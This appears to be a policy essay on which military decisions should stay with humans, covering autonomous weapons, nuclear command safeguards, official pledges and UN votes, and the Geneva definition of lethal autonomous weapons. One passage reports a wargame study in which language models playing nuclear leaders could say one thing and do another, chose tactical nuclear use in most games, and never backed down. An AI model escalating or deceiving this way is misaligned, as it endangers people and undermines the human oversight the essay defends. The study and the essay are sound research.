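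The two sides disagreed less about the weapons of 2007 than it seems, because Sparrow himself classed existing systems with other long-range weapons that may go astray. The more immediate problem is proving a commander's guilt. Commanders are criminally responsible for subordinates only if they knew, or should have known, that the subordinates planned a crime, and a commander who could not have understood the software has a good defence. Heyns suggested making states name the responsible person before they use such a weapon, fit it with recorders, and review the footage after every lethal use. None of these measures requires a human to approve each shot, so accountability is a good reason to reserve for humans the decision to switch a weapon on, but a weaker reason to reserve every later decision.

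### The dignity argument

Asaro argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that the killing is lawful and moral. He derives this duty from the human rights to life and due process. A court that replaced its judges with software might make fewer errors, but defendants would lose the chance to have a person consider whether the rule fits their case. In his reading, international humanitarian law also obliges soldiers to think about the lives they may take, and a correct calculation does not fulfill that obligation.

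Heyns thought the principle protects enemy fighters as well as civilians. He believed that someone should have to bear the moral burden of each death, and that delegating the decision to a machine removes the moment when a person might choose not to kill. Some critics say autonomous weapons treat people as vermin, and Heyns compared this image to a mechanised pesticide.

An obvious objection is that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect, in a way that accepted weapons do not. A reply with the same title, published in the same journal that year, calls that difference illusory. A defender can answer that the artillery officer at least chose to fire at a particular place and time, whereas nobody chooses the person who steps on a landmine.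 Heyns counts this lack of a human decision among the reasons states banned landmines. But the argument then also applies to some weapons that armies already own, such as munitions that search for their own targets, which makes it harder to persuade governments to accept it.

If a machine would kill fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision for the sake of dignity means accepting that some civilians will die for that principle. Heyns accepted this and called the principle an overriding consideration. Others reject the principle, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of relying on dignity, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

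Still, the argument has a lot of political force. The UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" when they called for urgent rules in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

A rule based on the dignity argument would be narrow but very strict. It would cover killing people but not shooting down an uncrewed missile, and a quick click on a screen would not satisfy it. Asaro wants the person deciding to have training, information and time to think, and to answer for the result. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* likewise finds that some duty-based arguments support particularly restrictive readings of "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners now use.

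### The view that existing law is enough

Some governments do not want a treaty to reserve any decisions for humans. According to the UN transcript of the September 2026 meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for restrictions beyond existing international humanitarian law. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in some respects, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States was less dismissive and asked for more work on how the existing rules apply. India warned against stigmatising new technology. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's final report.

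A reasonable argument against a further ban is that existing law already forbids the use of weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the ban might only stop armies from using machines that can tell them apart. Arkin also thought in 2013 that existing law was adequate, at least at first glance.

But that law deals most clearly with the first ground, poor performance, and people dispute whether it also requires a human to decide. Asaro finds this requirement implicit in the rules on distinction and proportionality, but a government that reads them differently has no reason to follow him. Austria told the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and Panama regretted that the experts' agreed report left out ethical considerations. If each state may choose its own form of control, the result will resemble the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents,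 in which each superpower judged its own safeguards.

### Four decisions compared

The table applies the six tests to four decisions that an autonomous algorithm could take.

| Test | Intercepting an incoming missile | Attacking a person | Retaliating in cyberspace | Crossing a border with armed force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | No loss if the target is a missile, irreversible if it is an airliner | Irreversible | Owners can restore data, but not lives lost when a hospital's power fails | Troops can withdraw, but any deaths are permanent |
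| Scale | Usually small | One death, or thousands if a whole fleet runs the same software | Hard to predict, since malicious code can spread | Possibly a whole war |
| Judgement | Little, if the object is certainly a missile | A great deal | A great deal, above all about who attacked | A great deal, both legal and political |
| Accountability | The officer who switched the system on | The person who approved the attack | The government | The government |
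| Escalation | Low, unless the system hits a crewed aircraft | Low in open war, high at a tense frontier | High, especially if the program hits the wrong country | Very high |
| Human contribution | Almost none in the last seconds, but a lot in deciding when to switch the system on | Usually substantial, less in an ambush | Little in blocking an attack, substantial before striking back | Substantial, with hours or days to decide |

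A sensible rule would let systems like Phalanx keep firing automatically but reserve for humans the decision to switch them on, including where and for how long. Giving a supervisor a veto adds only limited control because, as Heyns pointed out, such software may act in nanoseconds, on information that the supervisor cannot see.

The decision to attack a person is the one where the judgement test and the dignity argument both support reserving the choice for humans. There is also usually time to think before such an attack, at least when the attacker plans the strike.

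A treaty needs to distinguish between kinds of automated cyber operation. Asaro counts an automated cyber attack as an autonomous weapon if it can kill, but a program that only blocks hostile traffic on its owner's network resembles missile defence and can run without approval. Striking back is riskier because attackers often work through other people's computers. A program that retaliates automatically might disable a hospital in a third country because the attacker had used its server. The treaty could therefore let software defend its owner's network on its own and require a human to approve any action on someone else's.

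Sending armed force across a border carries the most serious risk of escalation, a concern that has little to do with dignity. An uncrewed aircraft that enters foreign airspace could start a war even if it killed nobody. Heyns feared that autonomous weapons would make targeted killing abroad easier, and that governments would go to war more readily if they had no soldiers to lose. Critics said the same objection would apply to any precision bomb. He replied that reducing the danger to one's own side differs from removing it. Even if he was right, human approval of each shot would not solve the problem, because the damage begins when a government decides to send the force. The treaty should reserve that decision for political leaders. It should also require an aircraft that loses contact with its operators to stay on its own side of the border.

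### When the tests conflict

The most common conflict is between high stakes and lack of time. Suppose a warship patrols beneath a busy air route while an enemy has anti-ship missiles nearby. The danger of hitting an airliner is a reason to require human approval, but a missile may arrive before anyone can give it. Drafters can move the human decision earlier, for instance by allowing automatic fire only after an officer has confirmed that the airspace is closed to civilian traffic. But the officer must then decide without knowing what will appear on the radar an hour later.

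Performance can also conflict with accountability and dignity. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly kill six civilians a year, and an autonomous gun would wrongly kill two. If the only objection to machines is that they make mistakes, the gun is the better choice. People who object in principle must either accept four more deaths a year or look for another arrangement, such as a system that advises the soldiers but lets them decide whether to fire. With good advice, the soldiers might make as few mistakes as the gun, but this isn't guaranteed.

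Competition makes both conflicts worse. Sparrow expected that once one country could fight without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to copy it. A navy that keeps people in control when its rival does not may lose. This gives states a reason to agree on which decisions to reserve for humans, since few will do so unilaterally for long.

### A short list or a graded scheme

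The rule could be a short list of absolute reservations: no machine may launch a nuclear weapon, attack a person or send armed force across a border. Such a list is easy to teach and leaves little room to plead special circumstances. It also suits the dignity argument, which applies to small attacks as well as large ones. Kahn (2022) calls Asaro's version of that view "Prohibitionism" and grants that its premises are intuitive and its policy consequences clear, though he prefers an alternative.

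A treaty that reserves too few decisions for humans can leave dangerous ones to software. Most states seem ready to reserve nuclear launch, but a treaty that stopped there would permit an autonomous strike on an early-warning radar. The government that lost the radar might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun, even though no software had controlled a nuclear weapon. Similarly, a ban on autonomous attacks on people would still leave them at risk if armies could program drones to attack the vehicles they are in.

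If a treaty reserves too many decisions for humans, states will refuse it or evade it. A navy that needed human approval for every use of force would have to choose between breaking the treaty and losing ships. It might relabel its missile defences as "automatic", as some governments tried to do with Phalanx. Or it might make approval a formality by giving the job to a poorly trained sailor who, in Asaro's view, may be no better than an automaton. Once crews get used to approving missile defence as a formality, they may approve attacks on people the same way.

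A graded scheme matches the degree of human control to the stakes. Software could intercept missiles within limits an officer had set. It could also defend a base against drones while a supervisor watched, with a realistic chance of stopping it. A person would approve each attack on people, and a head of government would approve any crossing of a border. Heyns considered a similar sorting of situations. He thought a weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the law, while one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Arkin's "graded introduction" of autonomous weapons follows the same logic.

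One problem with grading decisions by their stakes is that a weapon's owner will tend to rate the stakes low. Stakes can also change within minutes. A warning shot from an uncrewed patrol boat may be routine in the morning but very dangerous that afternoon, after a clash elsewhere on the coast.

Small decisions can also add up. Asaro recalls the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, in the Dow Jones. Few of the individual trades would have seemed important enough to need human approval. Two fleets of autonomous boats could start a battle in a similar way, each responding to the other's last move. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists failures that cascade at machine speed among the military objections to these systems. A graded scheme would therefore need limits on the combined effect of decisions, such as a rule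 that all the boats stop firing after the first exchange until a person decides what to do.

Governments are already moving towards a mixture. France described the experts' report of September 2026 as a double approach that prohibits some systems and regulates others. The Red Cross has also proposed prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest. Its *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) calls for meaningful human control over force. On the six tests, the absolute list should contain attacks on people, strikes on foreign networks and armed border crossings, because the stakes are high and there is usually time to think. Missile defence belongs in the graded part. Attacks on people will probably be the hardest of these to reserve for humans, because "attack" covers both a strike that officers have planned for a week and a burst of fire in an ambush.

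## Nuclear launch: the decision most states agree to reserve

A nuclear launch looks much easier to define than an attack on a person. It has no everyday version, and in most nuclear-armed states only one leader or a very small group can order it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine make the choice. Yet none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour when the United Nations voted in 2025 to demand human control over nuclear command systems. Part of the difficulty is that "the decision" can mean a single order or all the work that leads up to it.

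### Six steps to a launch

A launch in response to an attack has roughly six steps:

- Warning. Satellites and radars report what may be incoming missiles.
- Assessment. Officers judge whether the report is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading.
- Advice. Commanders brief the leader and set out options, mostly from plans written in advance.
- Order. The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons and chooses an option.
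- Authentication. The people who receive the order use codes to check that it is genuine.
- Release. Crews unlock the weapons and launch them.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take half that, so a leader under attack may have only a few minutes to order a response. If a leader decides to use nuclear weapons first, the process starts with consulting advisers.

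A promise to keep "human control of the decision", read literally, covers only the order to launch. A government could keep that promise even if software detected incoming missiles, classified the warning as real and recommended a response.

### What the Cold War safeguards protected

The best-known American safeguards apply to authentication and release. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a missile control centre, two officers had to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, where an allied unit or a rogue officer might have seized a weapon.

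Commanders want nuclear weapons to work whenever a leader orders their use and never otherwise. A lock helps prevent use without an order, but it could also delay or block a launch that a leader has ordered. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the locks did almost nothing to prevent an unauthorized launch.

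Even working locks don't help if a leader gives a genuine order because of a false alarm. The crews would check the codes, find them correct and launch.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was responsible for assessing warnings of a missile attack. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he doubted the United States would start a war with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

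It is hard to know how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have dismissed the alarm themselves. But a treaty that reserved only the launch order for humans would have let the Soviet Union replace him with a program. A modern program might recognise the reflections better than the 1983 computers did, but it would be less likely to have Petrov's knowledge that the satellites had been installed in a hurry.

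The Soviet Union came closer to automating the launch order than any other country is known to have come. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers and designers who described it after the Cold War, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for the flash, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and whether its links to the general staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, it passed launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers considered a version without the officers, but by most accounts the leadership rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still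 in service.

A serious argument for Perimeter was that a leader who is sure of retaliation even after his own death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a similar system for the United States in 2019, because faster missiles were leaving presidents less time to respond.

Perimeter also shows that the word "decision" can be interpreted broadly. Suppose a leader switches on a fully automatic version on Monday, and it launches on Tuesday after an earthquake and a communications failure. The government could say that a human made the decision on Monday. British prime ministers also decide in advance, in sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. But a commander still has to open the letter and judge whether the attack has really happened.

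### The pledges and their wording

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, collects most of the official statements in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

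The American position has been fairly steady, though not in every document. In 2026 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing presidential decisions "to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. It had made nearly the same promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. A 2023 draft of a US declaration on military AI, which other countries were to join, repeated the 2022 promise, but the current version leaves it out. A 2024 law made it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Stopping a nuclear exchange may also require quick, reliable orders, but neither the 2022 joint working paper nor the 2024 statement with China mentions stopping one.

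Russia made its own statement in a 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The report affirms "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", in a translation quoted by *Messages from Moscow* (2026). *Messages from Moscow* describes the statement as encouraging and as one its writer had not seen Russia make before. The wording is broad but vague, since a "decisive" human role is compatible with a great deal of automation.

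China's 2024 statement with the United States is narrower. On reducing nuclear risks in general, China holds that no measures "can be universally applied" because nuclear-armed states differ so much, according to a briefing book from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). China would rather other states rule out using nuclear weapons first.

The texts cover different steps. The table gives a literal reading of three of them, including the General Assembly's 2025 resolution.

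| Step | US, Britain and France, 2022 | US and China, 2024 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Only if "critical to informing" the decision | No | Yes |
| Assessment | Yes, if critical | No | Yes |
| Advice | Yes, if critical | No | Yes |
| Order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication | Yes, as part of "executing" | No | Yes |
| Release | Yes, as part of "executing" | Unclear | Yes |

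None of these texts is a treaty, and each government decides for itself what counts as human control. Kimball reports that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice.

### The United Nations votes

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until the weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

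The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

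Four countries that had promised human control, or were about to, voted against a resolution demanding it. The United States may have done so partly because it dislikes international rules on AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its complaint that a companion resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime". But Britain and France did not vote against the companion resolution, so they must have objected to something in the nuclear text, possibly its scope. States can promise human control over a decision without revealing anything, but a demand for oversight of whole command systems invites questions about how those systems work, which is among the most closely guarded military secrets.

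At the NPT conference in spring 2026, one draft of the final document called for human control "at all times", but the next replaced this with a general reference to emerging technologies, as Elbahtimy recounts in *One Day To Go*. The conference ended without agreement on any document. Russia and the United States had both affirmed human involvement in their reports to the conference.

Countries without nuclear weapons have kept up the pressure through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. On 4 December 2026, at the treaty's first review conference, held in New York, its 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The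 call makes automating a launch harder politically, but all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting.

### When software builds the picture

A leader can personally make the final decision to launch and still have very little control over it. Suppose one program combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack with 97 percent confidence, and another ranks three responses. The president, woken at three in the morning, has six minutes to choose. This process would still comply with every pledge to leave the launch order to a human.

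An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launches. Kimball likewise expects the danger to come from algorithm-generated lists of countermoves and from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. He quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, warning that software that merges many sources may give leaders "false confidence" in what they see. The officer in charge of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already "integral" to his command's mission of analysing data, though that doesn't mean it assesses attack warnings.

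Some arithmetic shows why the merging of sources matters. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* the chance that a sensor falsely reports one. If the sensor never misses a real attack, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that on any given day the chance of an attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. An alarm is then genuine only about 1 percent of the time, even though the sensor is right on almost every day. If a second sensor of the same quality also reports an attack, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, the figure rises to about 99 percent. But if a single program processes both signals, one fault could produce both alarms, and the figure might still be near 1 percent even though the president sees two confirmations. Whatever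 the actual numbers, how much a second alarm adds depends on whether its source is separate from the first.

In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. They could check because staff at the stations still had the original data and had not relied on the faulty display.

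Keeping AI out of nuclear forces altogether would be a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that it could process satellite and radar data faster, giving leaders more time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) sees benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Maintenance software poses little danger to the launch decision. Faster warning is harder to judge, because the extra minutes help only if someone uses them to check the warning.

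### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play leaders of rival nuclear powers. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another over 21 games and 329 turns. Each model chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one intention and act on another.

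At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one intended for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because a real leader under attack would also face a deadline.

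We can't estimate from these results how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the scenarios put the models under severe pressure, and stronger models have since replaced all three. No humans played for comparison, either. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

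AI Frontiers objects that the models in such studies make choices that governments will keep for themselves. This is a good objection if the worry is about the launch order, but it is weaker at the advice step, where an officer might ask a model for options without anyone regarding this as delegation. A model that rarely considers backing down could leave that option off the list.

### Turning the principle into safeguards

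Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps with early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and no AI would select targets for nuclear war plans or revise them during a war. He also proposes regular reports to a standing group of experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also proposes independent audits.

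Physical separation is probably the easiest of these to accept, since governments could still use AI for warning. It stops a program from launching a missile but wouldn't stop a president who believes a false alarm from ordering a launch. Kimball's proposal to abandon plans for prompt retaliation would help more with false alarms, because a leader who can wait an hour can find out whether any missiles have landed. But waiting is safe only if enough weapons would survive an attack, and AI that tracks submarines and mobile launchers could make leaders less confident that they would.

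Testing through exercises and wargames is another partial remedy. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Association) that they are crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

A treaty article based on these proposals might read:

> 1. Only a person may order the use of a nuclear weapon. Setting conditions under which software would later issue the order does not satisfy this rule.
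> 2. No software may authenticate an order or release a weapon unless at least two authorised people act, after the order, to let it proceed.
> 3. Each Party shall keep software that detects or assesses an attack physically separate from any system that can transmit a launch order.
> 4. A trained officer shall assess every warning of attack before it reaches a person who can order a launch. The officer shall have direct access to data from at least two kinds of sensor, and no single program may have combined those data.
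> 5. During a nuclear alert, software may not choose or rank nuclear targets or recommend the use of nuclear weapons.
> 6. Software may delay or prevent a launch.
> 7. Each Party shall report every year on how it carries out this article.

Paragraph 1 would rule out a fully automatic Perimeter but allow the British letters, because a submarine commander still gives the final order. Paragraph 4 would keep a human in the job Petrov held. If the existing Perimeter works as its designers described, it would probably violate paragraph 3, because its sensors help unlock the command rockets, so Russia would have a strong reason to refuse that paragraph. The United States might resist paragraph 5, since computers have helped prepare nuclear war plans for decades and officers may want to revise those plans quickly once a war has begun.

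The article would still allow a leader acting alone to order a nuclear attack for bad reasons, even if every human safeguard worked perfectly. It also wouldn't settle what happens after a weapon is released. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is meant to cross an ocean, and a person could lawfully launch it and leave its software to choose among several ports days later. To prevent this, paragraph 1 would have to require the person who gives the order to name the target as well.

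## Defining the decision to attack: the text agreed in Geneva

For conventional weapons too, who names the target largely determines which weapons count as autonomous. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in paragraph 25 of its final report. The chair called it a working characterisation. It identifies the weapons to which the report's other provisions, and perhaps a later treaty, would apply, but it bans nothing by itself. International humanitarian law (IHL) still governs weapons outside this characterisation, as France reminded delegates in the debate on 31 August (United Nations, 2026, transcript).

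### The wording and how it changed

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes the main sentence. The table compares it with the draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

| September 2026 | December 2025 |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" |
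| "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | "that can identify, select, and engage a target" |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Nothing equivalent in the main sentence |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" |

After the main sentence, sub-paragraph (a) covers targets that people have chosen, (b) covers attacks that kill nobody, and (c) leaves room for later changes. Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. Several of the hardest cases depend on these spoken explanations.

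The wording stayed open until almost the end. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because he was still thinking about it, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript.

### Capability instead of purpose

The chair explained that the words "is capable of" place a system in the category because of what it can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. China had wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device that lights up a battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. India also preferred a reference to design.

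In den Bosch answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found was also extremely good at destroying tanks. He added that intentions are not always clear. This seems right, and the Biological Weapons Convention had the same problem with purposes that inspectors could not see. A manufacturer could claim that an armed drone is meant for surveillance and carries weapons only to defend itself. China's example is also weaker than it looks, because a flare that bursts over a fixed point doesn't identify or select a target and so would fall outside the text.

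A capability test covers many weapons, however. A drone that fires unless its supervisor stops it can complete an attack without intervention, so having a human on the loop does not take it out of the category. Many drones also have a setting that determines whether they ask for approval or fire by themselves. Under the main sentence alone, such a drone would be a LAWS even while its operator approved every shot. But sub-paragraph (a) excludes a system when people have chosen the specific target, so the same drone's classification might change from one attack to the next.

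That works for a rule about how armies use weapons, but a rule about making or exporting them needs one answer for each model. The safer answer is to count any mode that a crew can switch on in the field.

The main sentence also does not settle whether a drone is already "capable" of something it could do after a software update. The December draft covered updates separately, in a request that states review any change that significantly affected how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. A treaty could do the same if it required the review before anyone installed the update.

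### Whether "identify" belongs beside "select" and "engage"

Participants in the talks disagreed for years over "identify" and "select", but nobody seriously disputed the meaning of "engage". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces the history in detail. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treated searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting. In 2019 the GGE listed identification, selection and engagement separately, but joined them with "or". The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the provisional text of November 2024 read "identify and/or select, and engage".

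In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify", reasoning that a system has to identify a target before it can select it. Many delegations liked the shorter version because it left fewer loopholes. Others objected that armies treat identification and selection as separate stages, and that merging them might bring in weapons the group had never meant to discuss. The word was restored in December.

The word "and" matters because each verb it joins is another condition a weapon must meet to count as a LAWS. Suppose officers write a target profile for one type of armoured vehicle, and a drone then finds and attacks vehicles that match it. The drone's owner could argue that the officers did the identifying, so the drone performs only two of the three functions and isn't a LAWS. The first sentence of sub-paragraph (a) rules out this argument by keeping a system in the category if it decides which members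 of a class of targets to attack, even if people defined the class in advance.

"Identify" is still ambiguous. Sari finds five meanings in the group's debates:

- detecting that something is there;
- recognising one particular target that a person chose earlier;
- matching an object or person to a stored profile;
- writing that profile before the weapon is switched on;
- judging whether the target is a lawful one.

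A drone may be able to match a lorry to the profile of an army lorry but unable to judge whether attacking it is lawful, because it cannot detect that the lorry is carrying wounded soldiers. If "identify" meant making that legal judgement, a government could claim that its drone was not a LAWS because it was too crude to make one. In September 2025 delegations discussed an ICRC proposal that would have defined "identify" as matching an object to a target profile. The December draft left this definition out, but a treaty should include it.

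Sari thinks the argument over verbs and connectors is partly misplaced. People do some of the identifying and selecting even for a highly autonomous weapon, because they choose the class of targets and write the profile. He would define these weapons by how operator and machine divide the work. This is a better guide to the hard cases than the verbs are, and sub-paragraph (a) already partly defines them this way.

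### The words on loss of life

The group's mandate concerned "lethal" systems, but states disagreed about whether a definition should depend on killing. A draft in September 2025 said "lethal" referred to "the capacity to cause death to a person", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair removed this during the session, but the disagreement returned a year later, when he proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence.

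South Korea, Israel and Greece supported the addition. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the category if a civilian lost a limb and survived. Switzerland pointed out that IHL protects objects as well as people, and Brazil suggested "physical force" instead. Belgium worried about cyber weapons and less-lethal weapons, according to the transcript of the next morning's meeting (United Nations, 2026).

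In den Bosch insisted that death could not be a condition, since nobody knows until after an attack whether it has killed anyone. The final wording does mention a result, but "is capable of" applies to that result too, so the test is whether the system could kill. A drone that can kill is still a LAWS when it destroys only an empty lorry, and sub-paragraph (b) deals with such uses.

A jammer that picks its own radio targets would normally fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether cyber operations do. A program that cuts a hospital's power can kill patients, but Sari treats autonomous weapons as systems that engage their targets with kinetic (physical) force. A treaty that reserves decisions about attacks on foreign networks for humans would therefore need a separate clause covering those attacks.

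### A specific group or a class

The most important distinction in the text is in sub-paragraph (a). A system is a LAWS if people tell it to look for enemy tanks and it finds and chooses them, but not if people have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the personnel had identified. The people who determine the target must be those who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack, so a programmer who wrote a target profile years earlier doesn't count.

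Norway accepted that a vehicle with a known number plate was a specific target and that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road was a specific group, but it considered "enemy vehicles" only a class. It also thought that three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not form a group, which is odd, because a person would have picked out each of them.

The ICRC, Bangladesh and others preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to choose every target. The chair refused because the word "group" would then add nothing. His version lets software decide which tanks in the convoy to hit, and in what order. It also leaves at risk anyone who has joined the convoy since the officer last looked, such as the driver of a civilian fuel lorry.

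Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates, and Pakistan worried about systems that could wait a long time before striking. The chair therefore proposed requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. Singapore replied that nobody can specify the exact moment when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target, and Türkiye objected that the change would classify many existing fire-and-forget weapons as LAWS.

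Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Singapore thought an operator could anticipate circumstances but not determine them, and proposed wording to that effect. Brazil rejected Singapore's wording because a weapon would still fall outside the category if its operators had chosen a target but could not predict the conditions of the attack.

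Before the adoption, the chair read out an explanation that covers who chose the group but not how long the choice stays valid. If an officer designates a convoy of tanks at noon and the munition circles for six hours, the tanks may have left by evening and a line of buses may be on the same road. A treaty could make the officer's choice expire after a set time, or as soon as the munition loses track of the original vehicles.

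### Six weapons sorted

A missile that a soldier fires at a designated tank does not count as an autonomous weapon, because the soldier has chosen the target and the missile's sensors only help it hit. The disputed cases are missiles that find their target after launch. If the soldier expects the missile to find one particular tank, the soldier has still selected the target. Sari thinks a missile allowed to attack any tank in a valley begins to resemble an autonomous weapon, and the chair's explanation supports treating it as one. In March 2026 some delegations still feared that the text would cover ordinary homing missiles.

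A loitering munition that finds its targets by matching a profile is the clearest case inside the category. Harpy, for example, compares radar signals with a library of hostile ones and strikes any match, which could kill the radar's crew. But Türkiye argued that some loitering munitions should stay outside the category because a human designates the target and the machine chooses only when to strike.

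A ship's close-in defence gun seems to fall inside the definition, though this is the most disputed of the six cases. Phalanx performs every step from search to firing by itself. Its crew has chosen a class of targets rather than a particular missile, and the gun could kill the crew of an aircraft. But Czechia warned against automatically covering missile defences that have to react very quickly. In 2018 Britain argued that Phalanx could detect a target using parameters set by its controller, but could not select one by its own reasoning. That argument excludes too much, because it would also exclude Harpy, which works from a stored library.

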